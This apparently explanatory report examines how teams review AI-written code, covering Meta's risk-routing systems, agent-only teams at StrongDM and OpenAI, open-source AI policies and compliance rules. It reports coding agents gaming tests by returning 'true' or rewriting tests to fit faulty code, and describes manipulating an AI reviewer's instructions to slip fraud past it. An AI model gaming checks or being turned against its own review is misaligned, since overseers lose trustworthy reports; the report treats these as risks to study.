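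### What a fair trial would look like

A fair trial would take changes that had already passed every RADAR check and send a random half of them to human reviewers. Both halves would contain the same kinds of change, so a large difference in incidents, reverts or later repairs would be due to the human review. The reviewers shouldn't know that RADAR had approved the changes, because they might then read them less carefully. It would also help to record what the reviewers asked for, because a clearer function name is of some use to the next person who edits the code, even though it may not prevent an incident this month.

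The trial would have to be very large, because incidents are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of these changes causes an incident when nobody reads it, and human review halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Meta would need about 470,000 changes in each group. At 25,000 reviews a day and 60% approval, it could fill both groups in about nine weeks. But people would have to read all 470,000 changes in one of the groups, and Meta built RADAR to save them that kind of work.

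Meta could estimate the value of human review more easily by comparing changes just below its risk threshold with changes just above it. A change at the 49th percentile and one at the 51st have almost the same predicted risk, but under a threshold of 50% only the first can merge without a human reviewer. The AI reviewer could assess changes on both sides, and Meta could compare the incident rates of those the AI approved. If human review prevents incidents, the rate should be higher just below the threshold. This would measure the value of human review only for changes near the threshold, but those are the ones that matter when a company decides whether to move it.

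Most companies have too few incidents to use either method. They could instead have people read a random sample of automatically approved changes after the merge and count the serious faults, which at least doesn't require waiting for an incident.

### StrongDM's rule against human review

RADAR still sends risky changes to people, but StrongDM, which makes security software, set up a team in July 2025 that has no human review at all. The team's two rules are that people may not write the code and may not review it, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* by McCarthy (2026), the company's co-founder and technology chief. McCarthy also suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. People call such an operation a "dark factory", after factories where robots work with the lights off (Stanford Law School, *Built by Agents,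 Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, 2026).

The rule against writing code by hand began as a hunch. The team soon found that its agents cheated. An agent could pass a narrow test with a function that always returned "true", or rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe how someone would use the product from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A model judges the results, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the share of scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user.

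To run these scenarios, StrongDM built working copies of the services its product connects to, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the copies and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, reports that agents built the copies from each service's public documentation. An agent that misread the documentation could make the same mistake in the copy and in the product, and the scenarios would still pass. The team reduced this risk by requiring the copies to work with popular public programs that already connect to the real services.

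Satisfaction is a reasonable measure for a chat program, but StrongDM's product manages who has access to what. If 990 of 1,000 runs go well, the score is 99%, but in one of the other ten a dismissed employee may have kept access to the payroll. Attackers may also try things that nobody wrote a scenario for. *Refinement Code Review*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, accepts leaving some well-tested code unreviewed but makes an exception for security, because code with a security hole can work for years before an attacker finds it.

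McCarthy says that the models of late 2024 let agents work on code for long periods without errors piling up, but he gives no rates of faults, incidents or security breaches. Willison saw working demonstrations, and StrongDM has published one program of about 32,000 lines. This shows that a team of three can build working software without reading the code, but it is still unknown whether that software is as safe as reviewed code. Willison also doubts that the method is worth copying if it adds $20,000 a month per engineer.

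### A million lines at OpenAI

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an internal OpenAI product for which the company's agent, Codex, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and later seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

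People may review the pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the code until they all approve. It often merges the result itself. The volume of code shows why the team stopped depending on human readers. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is an average of about 670 lines each, and each engineer was responsible for 3.5 pull requests a day, so reading them all would have meant more than 2,300 lines a day for each engineer.

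The team also has few checks that can block a merge. If a test passes on some runs and fails on others, the agents often deal with it later. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced less. The argument works for mistakes that someone notices quickly and can undo, but not for a leaked password or a wrongly deleted customer record, because fixing the code doesn't reverse the damage.

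The engineers still had to do some of the work that review would have done. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and they were soon spending every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences into the repository as rules, such as using shared functions instead of writing new ones, and set agents to find and fix violations. People can review most of these fixes in under a minute. Automatic checks also reject code that breaks the program's strict structure, in which each layer can use only certain others.

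Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, and a few outsiders are testing it. Lopopolo says that it "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", but doesn't say how often it breaks or how that compares with other OpenAI products. The team doesn't yet know whether the program's design will stay coherent over several years. Lopopolo also warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and structure.

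Both teams also had the advantage of starting from scratch. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, compares most teams' situation to that of self-driving cars sharing roads with human drivers. These teams have older code that both people and agents change, and much of what they know about it was never written down for an agent to read. Cate's more modest experiment looked for an automatic check that a pull request must pass before a person reviews it.

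### Laycock and Houck on what review is for

The Debian operating system project and the security organization OWASP require human review of every pull request. Newman and colleagues place them at one end of the debate and StrongDM and OpenAI at the other. Brian Houck of DX, which studies developer productivity, and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, are somewhere in between. Houck and Laycock disagreed on a conference panel in 2026 and then continued the argument in writing.

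Houck accepts that people can't read everything. DX found that the median pull request had grown by 64%, and Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review. But review has benefits besides finding defects, such as shared ownership and the chance for junior engineers to learn how experienced ones think. A company that automates review because it is slow may lose these benefits without noticing.

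Houck thinks much of the burden comes from bad habits that predate AI. A 2016 study of 911 developers at Microsoft found that only 26% always wrote a detailed description of their changes. Houck would have teams make changes smaller, explain them better and protect reviewers' time before using AI for routine checks. Developers in Houck's research wanted AI to flag risky changes, but not to merge code or take final responsibility for it. Houck wants AI to "make human review more valuable", and RADAR comes close to this because it saves people's attention for the changes that need it.

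Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, wants most of the same benefits but asks why a team should wait until the code is finished to get them. By then the author has already built something, and the reviewer has to decide whether it was the right thing to build. Laycock would "shift the judgment left", meaning to an earlier stage of the work:

| What people want from review | What Laycock would do instead |
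|---|---|
| Alternative solutions | Discuss them before building one |
| Shared knowledge | Have two people work on the problem together |
| Training for junior engineers | Let them work with experienced engineers who are still thinking it through |
| Shared ownership | Build and run the software as a team |
| A consistent design | Design it together, then enforce the main rules with automatic checks |
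| Correct formatting and no known security faults | Automate the checks |

Laycock would still have people review some changes, such as a new architecture, code that crosses a security boundary, or anything the team isn't confident about, but doesn't want an AI reviewer to take over the rest in the same process, which would be "automating the ceremony". If a change doesn't need a person's judgment, Laycock thinks the team should ask why it needs a review at all. This criticism of systems like RADAR is the opposite of Houck's.

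Houck and Laycock disagree most sharply about how to maintain people's understanding of the code. Houck worries about "cognitive debt" and "intent debt", which build up when a program grows while the people responsible for it understand less and less of how it works and why. Laycock agrees the problem is real but thinks compulsory pull requests are a weak defense against it, arguing that "we need engineers to understand systems, not diffs."

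Newman and colleagues' survey gives some support to both Houck and Laycock. Half of the respondents said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed, which suggests that review is already becoming less useful for one of the purposes Houck wants to protect. But 44% said that code authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a change, and 20% disagreed. Many teams are therefore moving away from the early conversations that Laycock's plan depends on. A team that dropped review without starting those conversations would stop sharing knowledge through review before it had another way to do so.

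Agents also weaken one of Laycock's reasons for discussing a design before building it. Discussing alternatives in advance made sense when building one took a week. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed now have AI quickly build a design to try it out, and they review the design and the code together. This can lead to a better discussion than one at a whiteboard because the team can see how the idea works, but it can also make people reluctant to question something that already runs.

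Adams and colleagues also considered the loss of knowledge at Meta. They say an analysis of their network showed that the trade-off is currently favorable, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. Few engineers learn much from reading a change that removes dead code. Adams and colleagues don't give the figures, and they expect the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more kinds of change.

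### What early design can't replace

Some of what a reader contributes depends on seeing the finished code. *The End of Code Review* divides review into four functions (finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping colleagues aware of changes) and argues that agents can do each more cheaply. In a response, *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, Allspaw (2026) calls this the "substitution myth". The argument splits a person's work into measurable tasks, shows that a machine can do each one, and leaves out whatever held the tasks together.

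If an experienced engineer can't understand a change, the reviewer should count that as a problem, because the next person to repair the code will probably be confused too. An AI reviewer may not expose this problem, since it can process code that no person on the team could follow. A human reader may also notice that something is missing, or ask whether the change should exist at all. Laycock would have the team ask whether the change should exist before work starts, but that design session wouldn't reveal things an agent adds later without discussion, such as the foreign-currency branch in the shop's tax fix.

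Allspaw offers no measurements, and people miss many of these problems too. RADAR also addresses one of Allspaw's criticisms, that automated review treats all changes alike. It checks a runbook's record of reverts and incidents, which is roughly like a reviewer examining a newcomer's work more closely than a veteran's.

Checks that depend on knowledge from outside the code are harder to automate. One of Allspaw's examples is a reviewer who remembers that "Legal told us not to log this field anymore." RADAR's list of signs that a change is safe includes added logging. If an agent at the online shop added a line that records customers' birth dates, a system with a similar list might merge it unless another check blocked it. Lopopolo's team puts everything it can into the repository, because Codex has no access to chat messages or people's memories. That would work for the lawyers' instruction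 if somebody wrote it down before the agent made the change.

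## Who answers for AI-written code, and what do the rules require?

If an agent adds a line of code that records customers' birth dates and the shop's lawyers object, someone at the shop has to explain how the line got into the program and deal with the data it collected. An AI reviewer may have approved the change, but nobody can discipline or sue it.

### Three things an approval can supply

When a human reviewer approves a change, the approval can supply:

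- a judgment on whether the code is good enough
- a person who bears responsibility if it isn't
- a second person, so that one insider can't change the program alone

Code review can provide a second person, judgment and responsibility, often but not always together. A colleague who approves a refund fix without reading it is a second person but hasn't judged the code. When a maintainer working alone reads an agent's code carefully and merges it, they judge the code and take responsibility for it, but no second person checks it.

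An AI reviewer can judge code, but it can't bear responsibility for it, because it has no job, money or reputation to lose. A vendor could promise by contract to pay for faults its reviewer missed, but then the vendor would be responsible, not the model.

Whether an AI reviewer can stand in for the second person depends on who controls it. Suppose a programmer wants to send small refunds to a private account. A human reviewer would have to be careless or join in the fraud. Nobody can bribe an AI reviewer, but a programmer who can edit its instructions could tell it to ignore the refund code. The programmer could also try disguised versions on the same model in private. If it misses each version with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is

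1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A colleague who saw 20 versions of the same odd change would become suspicious. The AI check is stronger if another team owns its instructions and can see every run, but then the protection comes partly from the people on that team.

GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* defends human approval by describing the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to take responsibility for it. It says the original merge button needed a "thumbs up from another developer". If an administrator now lets Copilot give the only required approval and the author merges the change, a person is still responsible for the code, but no second person was involved.

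Linux kernel developers have argued about the same distinction. Reviewers who give a change the "Reviewed-by" tag are formally stating, under the "Reviewer's statement of oversight", that they have examined it and believe it is worth adding to the kernel. When the bot Sashiko issued such a statement in May 2026, Kozlowski objected that a bot cannot make one and told it to "stop faking tags".

The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The certificate states that the submitter has the right to contribute the code under the project's license. It doesn't cover whether the code works, so the document also makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole.

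### What five open-source projects allow

The table compares the kernel's rules, set out in the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, with those of four other projects. LLVM makes tools for building compilers, and curl transfers data over the internet. Debian and Gentoo are operating systems based on Linux. Debian's rules are in its *General Resolution* (2026), and Gentoo's are in its *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024).

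| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure | What the submitter must do | Problem behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed | Requested | Understand and defend everything submitted | Scarce review time |
| LLVM | Allowed | Expected if AI wrote a substantial part | Read and review all of it, and answer questions | A rise in low-value AI contributions |
| Debian | Allowed | Encouraged | Understand, review and test it | Disagreement among members about AI |
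| Gentoo | Banned | Not applicable | Not applicable | Copyright, quality and ethics |
| curl | Allowed | Required for vulnerability reports | Meet the ordinary standards for code | False vulnerability reports |

In August 2026, Debian's members ranked eight proposals on the use of AI, and the count compared each proposal with every other. The winner, a permissive proposal, beat all its rivals, including one that contributors should disclose substantial AI help, which lost by 148 votes to 203. A ban needed three times as many votes as "none of the above" but lost to it by 144 to 257. Many members were evidently still uneasy about AI-written code, since a proposal to keep AI output out of direct contributions, while letting people use AI for research and criticism, beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192.

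The resolution expects contributors to review AI output before they submit it, which one person can do alone. This is looser than the rule Newman and colleagues attribute to Debian, which requires human review of every pull request.

Gentoo's council banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024, partly out of concern that models produce plausible but meaningless content. That concern is much weaker now that models find bugs human reviewers missed. The council's objections about copyright, energy use and harm to workers don't depend on how good the code is. The ban covers only contributions to Gentoo, which can still distribute programs whose own developers used AI.

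LLVM's rules apply to AI reviewers as well as AI authors. They prohibit tools that post review comments before a person has checked them, so a bot that emails its findings directly to contributors, as Sashiko does, would need an exception. LLVM has granted one exception, for a bot that uses a language model to maintain one set of build files. As with Meta's fixed-rule scripts, people evaluated the task once and then allowed the bot to repeat it.

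Stenberg (2025), in *AI guidelines*, proposed a policy for curl because the project was receiving a growing amount of "AI slop" in its security reports. Jeff (2025) explains in a mailing-list post that reporters must now state where a finding came from. False security reports are especially burdensome because maintainers can't safely ignore a claim that attackers could exploit their program. The guidelines that curl adopted in 2025 allow AI help with code as long as the result meets the usual requirements for clarity, documentation and tests.

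### Why the kernel gave up its AI tag

The Linux kernel's experience shows how hard it is to get contributors to disclose their use of AI. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that kernel maintainers agreed at a 2025 meeting that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting rules, which arrived with Linux 7.0, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and model.

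By July 2026, developers were trying to simplify or remove the tag. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) wanted it to record only that someone had used a language model, since naming the product gave its maker free advertising. The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag, because people followed the rule unevenly and nobody had a clear use for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, disagreed in a message that Koolstra (2026) quotes, saying he didn't care about the product's name but wanted to know when someone had used a model.

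Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman had changed sides by October. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the version then in preparation had the tag, but developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. If AI had helped with half the commits, 40 of every 90 untagged commits would have involved AI, and a missing tag would be poor evidence that a person had worked alone.

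The kernel's current page on AI assistants no longer includes the tag, but disclosure remains part of the rules. Pinchart (2026), in *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, had pointed out that a separate document still asks for it. That document suggests naming the tools, the prompts, the affected parts of the change and the tests. Developers now want this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent history. According to a message in the kernel discussion, Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, also requires disclosure but forbids contributors to list AI as a co-author.

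LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that nobody will be able to trace later defects to AI-written code. That is a loss for researchers, but a tag on 10% of commits was already a poor way to trace them. LPAR also fears that the kernel's license will become unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated work gets no copyright and applicants must identify the human part. That fear is overstated for a program that contains decades of code written by people, but the problem could be serious for a new project that is almost entirely AI-written.

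### Why volunteers pay more for unread code

A company pays its reviewers, and its managers can deal with an author who keeps submitting code nobody has read. The company also benefits if the feature earns money. A volunteer maintainer reviews code in their spare time, often for a stranger who may disappear after the merge and leave the maintainer to repair the code for years.

According to LLVM's policy, projects would often review any change because a patch was a sign that its author might stay. Writing even a poor patch took some effort, which limited how many arrived. If a contributor now needs only five minutes to produce a patch with an agent, and each patch takes an hour to review, one hour of the contributor's work creates twelve hours of review.

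Under LLVM's policy, the benefit of a patch has to outweigh the reviewing effort it demands from maintainers, and the policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive". According to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project had always received nuisance contributions but managed without a formal policy until AI increased their number in 2025.

Losing future maintainers may matter more than the wasted hours. LLVM forbids using AI to fix issues labeled "good first issue", which are easy and seldom urgent because they are meant to teach newcomers the code. Even if an agent fixed such an issue perfectly, the project would lose most of the issue's value. Debian's defeated proposal for a ban included a related argument, that newcomers who depend on AI don't learn enough to replace members who burn out.

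The kernel project asks for more evidence from anyone whose AI assistant finds a bug. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant should try to build a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and then write and test a fix. It must state what it couldn't test and must never send anything itself. This moves the work of weeding out false reports back to the person who ran the tool.

### What laws and standards require

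Companies also face formal rules, most of which predate AI reviewers. They include the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, PCI DSS (the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards), and DO-178C (the guidance aviation regulators use when approving aircraft software). SLSA, a standard for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users, is voluntary, as is OWASP's guidance.

| Rule | Operative words or requirement | Does an AI approval satisfy it? |
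|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | "adequate internal control structure" | Not addressed |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, manual reviews | "individuals other than the originating code author" | No |
| SLSA 1.2, highest source level | Two "trusted persons" agree to each change | No |
| OWASP guidance | A human reviews every pull request | No |
| DO-178C, independent verification | "person(s) other than the developer", or an equivalent tool | Only if the tool qualifies |

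None of these rules prohibits using an AI reviewer as an extra check. The problem comes when a company wants to replace a person's approval with the AI's.

Sarbanes-Oxley makes managers assess their controls over financial reporting, but it doesn't mention code review. Companies usually respond by separating duties, so that whoever changes the accounting software can't also approve and release the change. Whether an AI reviewer can act as the separate approver depends on the company's written controls and whether its auditor accepts them. Meta avoids the question by leaving such code to people.

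PCI DSS allows both automated and manual review, so an AI reviewer can look for security faults. But if a company relies on manual review, the reviewer must be an individual who knows secure coding, and management must approve the release. The approver can be someone who is accountable for releases but neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so the person who judges the code and the person responsible for releasing it can be different people.

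Its wording leaves a gap when an agent writes the code. If the agent is the "originating code author", the programmer who gave it the ticket could review the change and be the only person to examine it. GitHub closes this gap on its own platform by not counting the approval of the person who assigned the ticket. SLSA closes it by requiring two trusted persons, which it defines as humans. For an agent's change, either both approve it, or one submits it and the other approves it.

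DO-178C comes closest to accepting a machine as an independent checker. Of its 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 30 require independence, which a tool may provide if its check is equivalent to a human's. A manufacturer that replaces a required check with a tool must qualify the tool, which means showing that it does the job reliably. This is much easier for a fixed-rule analyser than for a model that may produce different comments when run again on the same code.

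### Senior approval after outages

Some companies have added stricter rules of their own after something went wrong. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the connection with AI, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code.

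If Amazon's account is right, the reported rule targeted the wrong cause. Senior approval could still help, because an experienced engineer may know which other services a change could break. But it would help just as much with a risky change that a junior engineer wrote by hand.

A rule of this kind also depends on people disclosing that they used AI. Anyone who has to wait a week for senior approval, like the junior engineer in Chen and Stratton's study, has a strong reason not to mention the AI. The kernel's tag required only a line of text, and most contributors apparently still left it out. A company could avoid the problem by requiring senior approval for changes to critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

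### Is a signature without understanding worth anything?

All the permissive policies rely on a person who vouches for the code, which is worth little if that person doesn't understand it. Even a sincere signer can mislead the reviewer. Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, has found that people overestimate how well they understand code an agent produced, even when they have checked it. It adds that AI-generated work looks so much like a hard-working contributor's that maintainers feel they owe the submitter detailed feedback.

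Torvalds, who created Linux, also thinks that understanding the code is what matters, but he concludes that rules about tools are pointless. In the October debate, he sarcastically suggested banning compilers, so that programmers would have to prove their understanding by writing in assembly language, which is close to the instructions a processor runs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a compiler follows the exact definition of a programming language. Someone who understands the source code therefore knows what the program will do. When a programmer asks an agent to "allow refunds within 30 days", the request doesn't specify when the 30 days start, so the programmer has to read or test the code to find out what the agent chose.

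A human signature shows everyone whom to question about the code and gives that person a reason to be careful. This is a better argument for the signature than claiming that it proves understanding. The kernel's rules help enforce this responsibility by letting maintainers reject a series of patches without detailed review if the submitter can't defend it. LLVM also expects contributors to answer questions themselves and discourages them from passing a maintainer's feedback to a model.

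Accountability works best among people who will meet again. For *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The reasons included pride, professional integrity and reputation. The researchers then ran focus groups that did both ordinary and AI-assisted reviews. When colleagues reviewed the code, responsibility for it became shared. According to a summary by Newman and colleagues, AI review weakened this shared responsibility, partly because it involved little human contact and no reciprocity.

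The study was small, relied partly on what engineers said about themselves, and didn't test whether less accountability led to more faults. But it suggests that AI approval has a drawback that a count of missed bugs would leave out, because engineers may take less care when they don't expect a colleague to read their code.

A signature is a weaker safeguard when the signer has little to lose or too little time to read the code. A stranger with a new account can abandon the account after one bad patch. A senior engineer who has two hours to approve 40 AI-assisted changes gets three minutes for each, and the company will hold that engineer responsible for faults that nobody could reliably find in that time.

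## How should a team arrange the review of mixed human and AI code?

A senior engineer who has three minutes to review each AI-assisted change needs either fewer changes to approve or changes that are easier to judge. Most practices that developers recommend meet one of these needs, but researchers have tested few of them.

### What developers say helps most

Newman and colleagues asked one group of survey respondents which of 14 practices they had used or seen, and which two had helped most with review. The table shows nine of them:

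| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent or decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before a person reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
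| Authors explain how they made the change, including any AI use | 18% | 10% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

A different group ranked ways of using AI in review. Their favorite was for authors to run an AI review before asking a person for one, and 69% had used or seen this practice. In a statistical model of the rankings, it had a 29% chance of coming first, compared with 20% for running several AI passes or agents. The margins of error overlap, so the order of these two is uncertain.

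These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues point out that such reports don't show that a practice is effective. The respondents were all reviewers, who may well like a practice that moves work to the author. Rare practices are also at a disadvantage because few people know them well enough to choose them. Only 12% had encountered training or sharing sessions, yet 10% put them among their top two.

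### Getting a change ready for a reader

In a self-review, the author reads the diff as a colleague would, often after an AI reviewer has commented on it, and fixes any problems. One engineering manager asks everyone to run the team's review agent first, then asks an AI the same questions about the pull request to check whether they did. Self-review takes authors' time. AI comments posted on the pull request can also make the code hard to find, so it makes sense to run the AI review privately. An author may still miss what a colleague would see, especially after misunderstanding the task.

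Meta has tried letting code authors review their own changes instead of getting a colleague's approval before the merge. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, which infers the code author's intent from sources such as the conversation with the coding agent. It separately turns the diff back into a plain description, then scores the "drift" between the two. If someone asked only for a new rounding rule, a foreign-currency branch in the diff could count as drift. When the signals look good, the code author can vouch for the change and merge it.

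Authors who saw the drift score reduced drift between versions by 5.76 points more, on a 100-point scale, than authors who didn't. But authors chose whether to use the interface that showed the score, and the result is borderline. Meta attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but it reverted 0.33% of them and 0.17% of ordinary ones. At such low rates, a few reverts can double the figure. Still, these results are no evidence that self-review can safely replace a colleague's review, and they provide little evidence about self-review as preparation for a colleague's review.

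A statement of intent explains why the change exists and what the author decided against. A model can draft it. Engineers gave a thumbs-up to 101 of the 112 ARCTIC intent summaries they rated. The author should still correct the draft, because a model can give a convincing reason the author never had. One interviewee's team keeps a short plan next to the code, with the design and the reasons for it.

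Written project knowledge helps both the coding agent and the AI reviewer. However, someone has to keep it current, and agents can take it too literally. One interviewee's agents enforced decisions that "were never intended to be that strict". Newman and colleagues suggest that large organizations pay a team to maintain these instructions.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping changes small and simple. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. They accepted more of the incorrect ones when the code was more complex. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* advises reviewers to request a smaller change if the diff touches more than five unrelated files or if they can't describe its purpose in one sentence.

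When a change is split, a reviewer may approve each part without seeing how the parts work together. Salesforce found that reading file by file stops working on large AI-generated changes, where one idea can be spread across the program's logic, configuration and tests. Splitting by purpose, with the code for each behavior kept together with its tests, is therefore better than putting all the tests in a separate pull request.

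Finally, a team can wait to request human review until the checks pass and the author has dealt with the AI's comments, so that people don't waste time on code that is about to change. This doesn't answer Laycock's objection to judging finished work, so a large change still needs a short design discussion first.

### Where to spend people's attention

Meta's RADAR lets low-risk changes skip human review, while another Meta system adds a reviewer to the riskiest ones. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the second system on 15,794 changes, all from the riskiest 5%. Half went through ordinary review. For the other half, the system assigned an extra reviewer who knew the files or the work of the change's author, and it warned authors who tried to merge without an expert's approval. Authors could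 override the warning by giving a reason.

With the extra reviewer, changes received 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The number of changes that ended up below the high-risk threshold rose by almost 10%, while the time from publishing a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%. This is better evidence than most practices have, but the trial didn't measure the number of faults. Authors could also avoid the extra approval by reworking a change until its risk score fell, and a lower score doesn't always mean safer code.

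A later trial compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer. When the method favored people with recent, substantial experience with the code, the chosen reviewers commented about 10% more, but the final risk scores didn't change significantly.

AI can also point people to the risky parts of a change, though they shouldn't read only those parts. On changes with a known problem, one of ARCTIC's top five findings was in the right place about 10% of the time, compared with 3% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, which is several versions old.

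Since models can share blind spots, a high-risk change may deserve an AI reviewer that runs on a different model from the author and starts without the author's conversation. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports an engineer's test of four AI review products on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places the products flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one of the four. Osmani takes this as a strong argument for mixing reviewers, but false alarms would also rarely overlap, and two runs of the same product might also flag different places. A second reviewer adds comments to check, but a team can try one on its own code to see whether it finds enough additional real faults to justify the work.

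People's time is best spent on whether the change should exist, whether its design will last, and whether it opens a security hole. Maddila and colleagues found that 19% of human comments at Meta concerned security, compared with 2% of AI comments. This exaggerates the gap, because the human sample included only comments that led to a fix, while the AI sample included comments that code authors ignored. Among a set of AI comments that authors had acted on, 20% concerned security. AI reviewers are therefore worth using for security, but a team shouldn't assume that an AI reviewer has checked security just because it left many comments.

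### Do AI labels help reviewers?

Some reviewers look for different faults when they know whether a person or an AI wrote the code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees checks every condition in human-written code for logic errors. Another said that learning an AI wrote the whole change makes reviewers ask "if this change is the right change at all". Others said that a label identifying AI code is hard to apply to mixed work, or that they don't find it useful.

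Experiments give mixed results:

- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study of 28 people who were poor at recognizing AI-written code. When told that a model had written it, they searched and verified more and repaired the code better. The task used short fragments, and the participants were fixing code, not deciding whether to approve it.
- In Singh and colleagues' experiment, labeling a revision as human or AI had no clear effect on whether developers accepted it.
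- Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* *Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. A note about AI use, assigned at random, did not change their ratings or the number of comments. A junior job title did lower their ratings of the same code.

Almost all the engineers in the Microsoft experiment used AI themselves, and some may not have noticed the note. The study measured opinions of the code, not how many of its planted bugs the reviewers found. Still, the results suggest that labels don't have to count against authors where AI use is normal, and that it might be better for a review tool to hide job titles.

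Labels could still make contributors worry about unfair treatment, as *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) notes about open-source projects. More detailed labels help only a little. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) cites a project that asks contributors to choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". In a team where agents draft nearly everything, most changes would get the same one or two labels, so the labels wouldn't help a reviewer decide where to look.

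A sentence about what the author checked helps the reviewer decide where to start. If the author writes, "The agent wrote the code and tests. I traced a payment through it, but I haven't checked refunds," the reviewer can start with refunds. *Plausible Is Not Enough* asked 239 practitioners which things are most useful to have with an AI-written change. A summary of the generated and hand-edited parts was chosen by 36%, and a statement that the author can explain and maintain the change by 34%. Only 13% chose the name of a future maintainer.

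### A payment change, from ticket to release

Suppose the online shop's payment provider sometimes takes a customer's money but its reply gets lost, so the shop shows an error. A new ticket says, "If the provider doesn't reply within ten seconds, send the charge again." The danger is that the customer pays twice. A sensible process might look like this:

| Step | Who or what checks | Against what | What sends it back |
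|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | An engineer responsible for payments | The rule that a customer pays once per order | No worked case for a lost reply |
| Self-review | The human author of record, with an AI reviewer | The ticket | Code the author can't explain or didn't ask for |
| Automated checks | The compiler, a static analyser and tests the author can't edit | Fixed rules and the ticket's worked cases | Any failure |
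| Routing | A rule that recognizes payment code | The team's list of sensitive areas | A change too large to review, or one with unrelated parts |
| AI review | A different model in a fresh session | The ticket, project rules and surrounding code | A fault it can reproduce |
| Human review | A second payments engineer, who didn't write the ticket | The purpose, the design and the security rules | A wrong assumption or an unsafe design |
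| Gradual release | Monitoring of 1% of orders | One charge per order | Any double charge |

The agent's first version gives each attempt a new reference number, so the provider treats the second attempt as a new purchase. The agent's own test passes because its simulated provider never takes the first payment. In the ticket's worked case, the simulated provider takes the first payment but loses the reply, and the test fails because it counts two charges. The author sends the change back, and the agent reuses the original reference number so the provider recognizes the repeat.

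The AI reviewer then finds that refunds use the same function but have no reference number, so the shop could send a refund twice. It runs the code and reproduces the fault. The agent fixes it, and all the automated checks run again.

The second payments engineer starts with any changes to the tests and automated checks, as GitHub's guide recommends, in case the agent weakened them. The engineer then follows one charge from the checkout button to the provider and back, and confirms that the new test fails on the old code. The contract gives the provider 30 seconds to reply, so a retry after ten seconds would often begin while the first attempt was still running. The ticket, which every earlier check had relied on, was wrong. The engineer sends the change back to the ticket stage and has the author remove a log message that contains card details.

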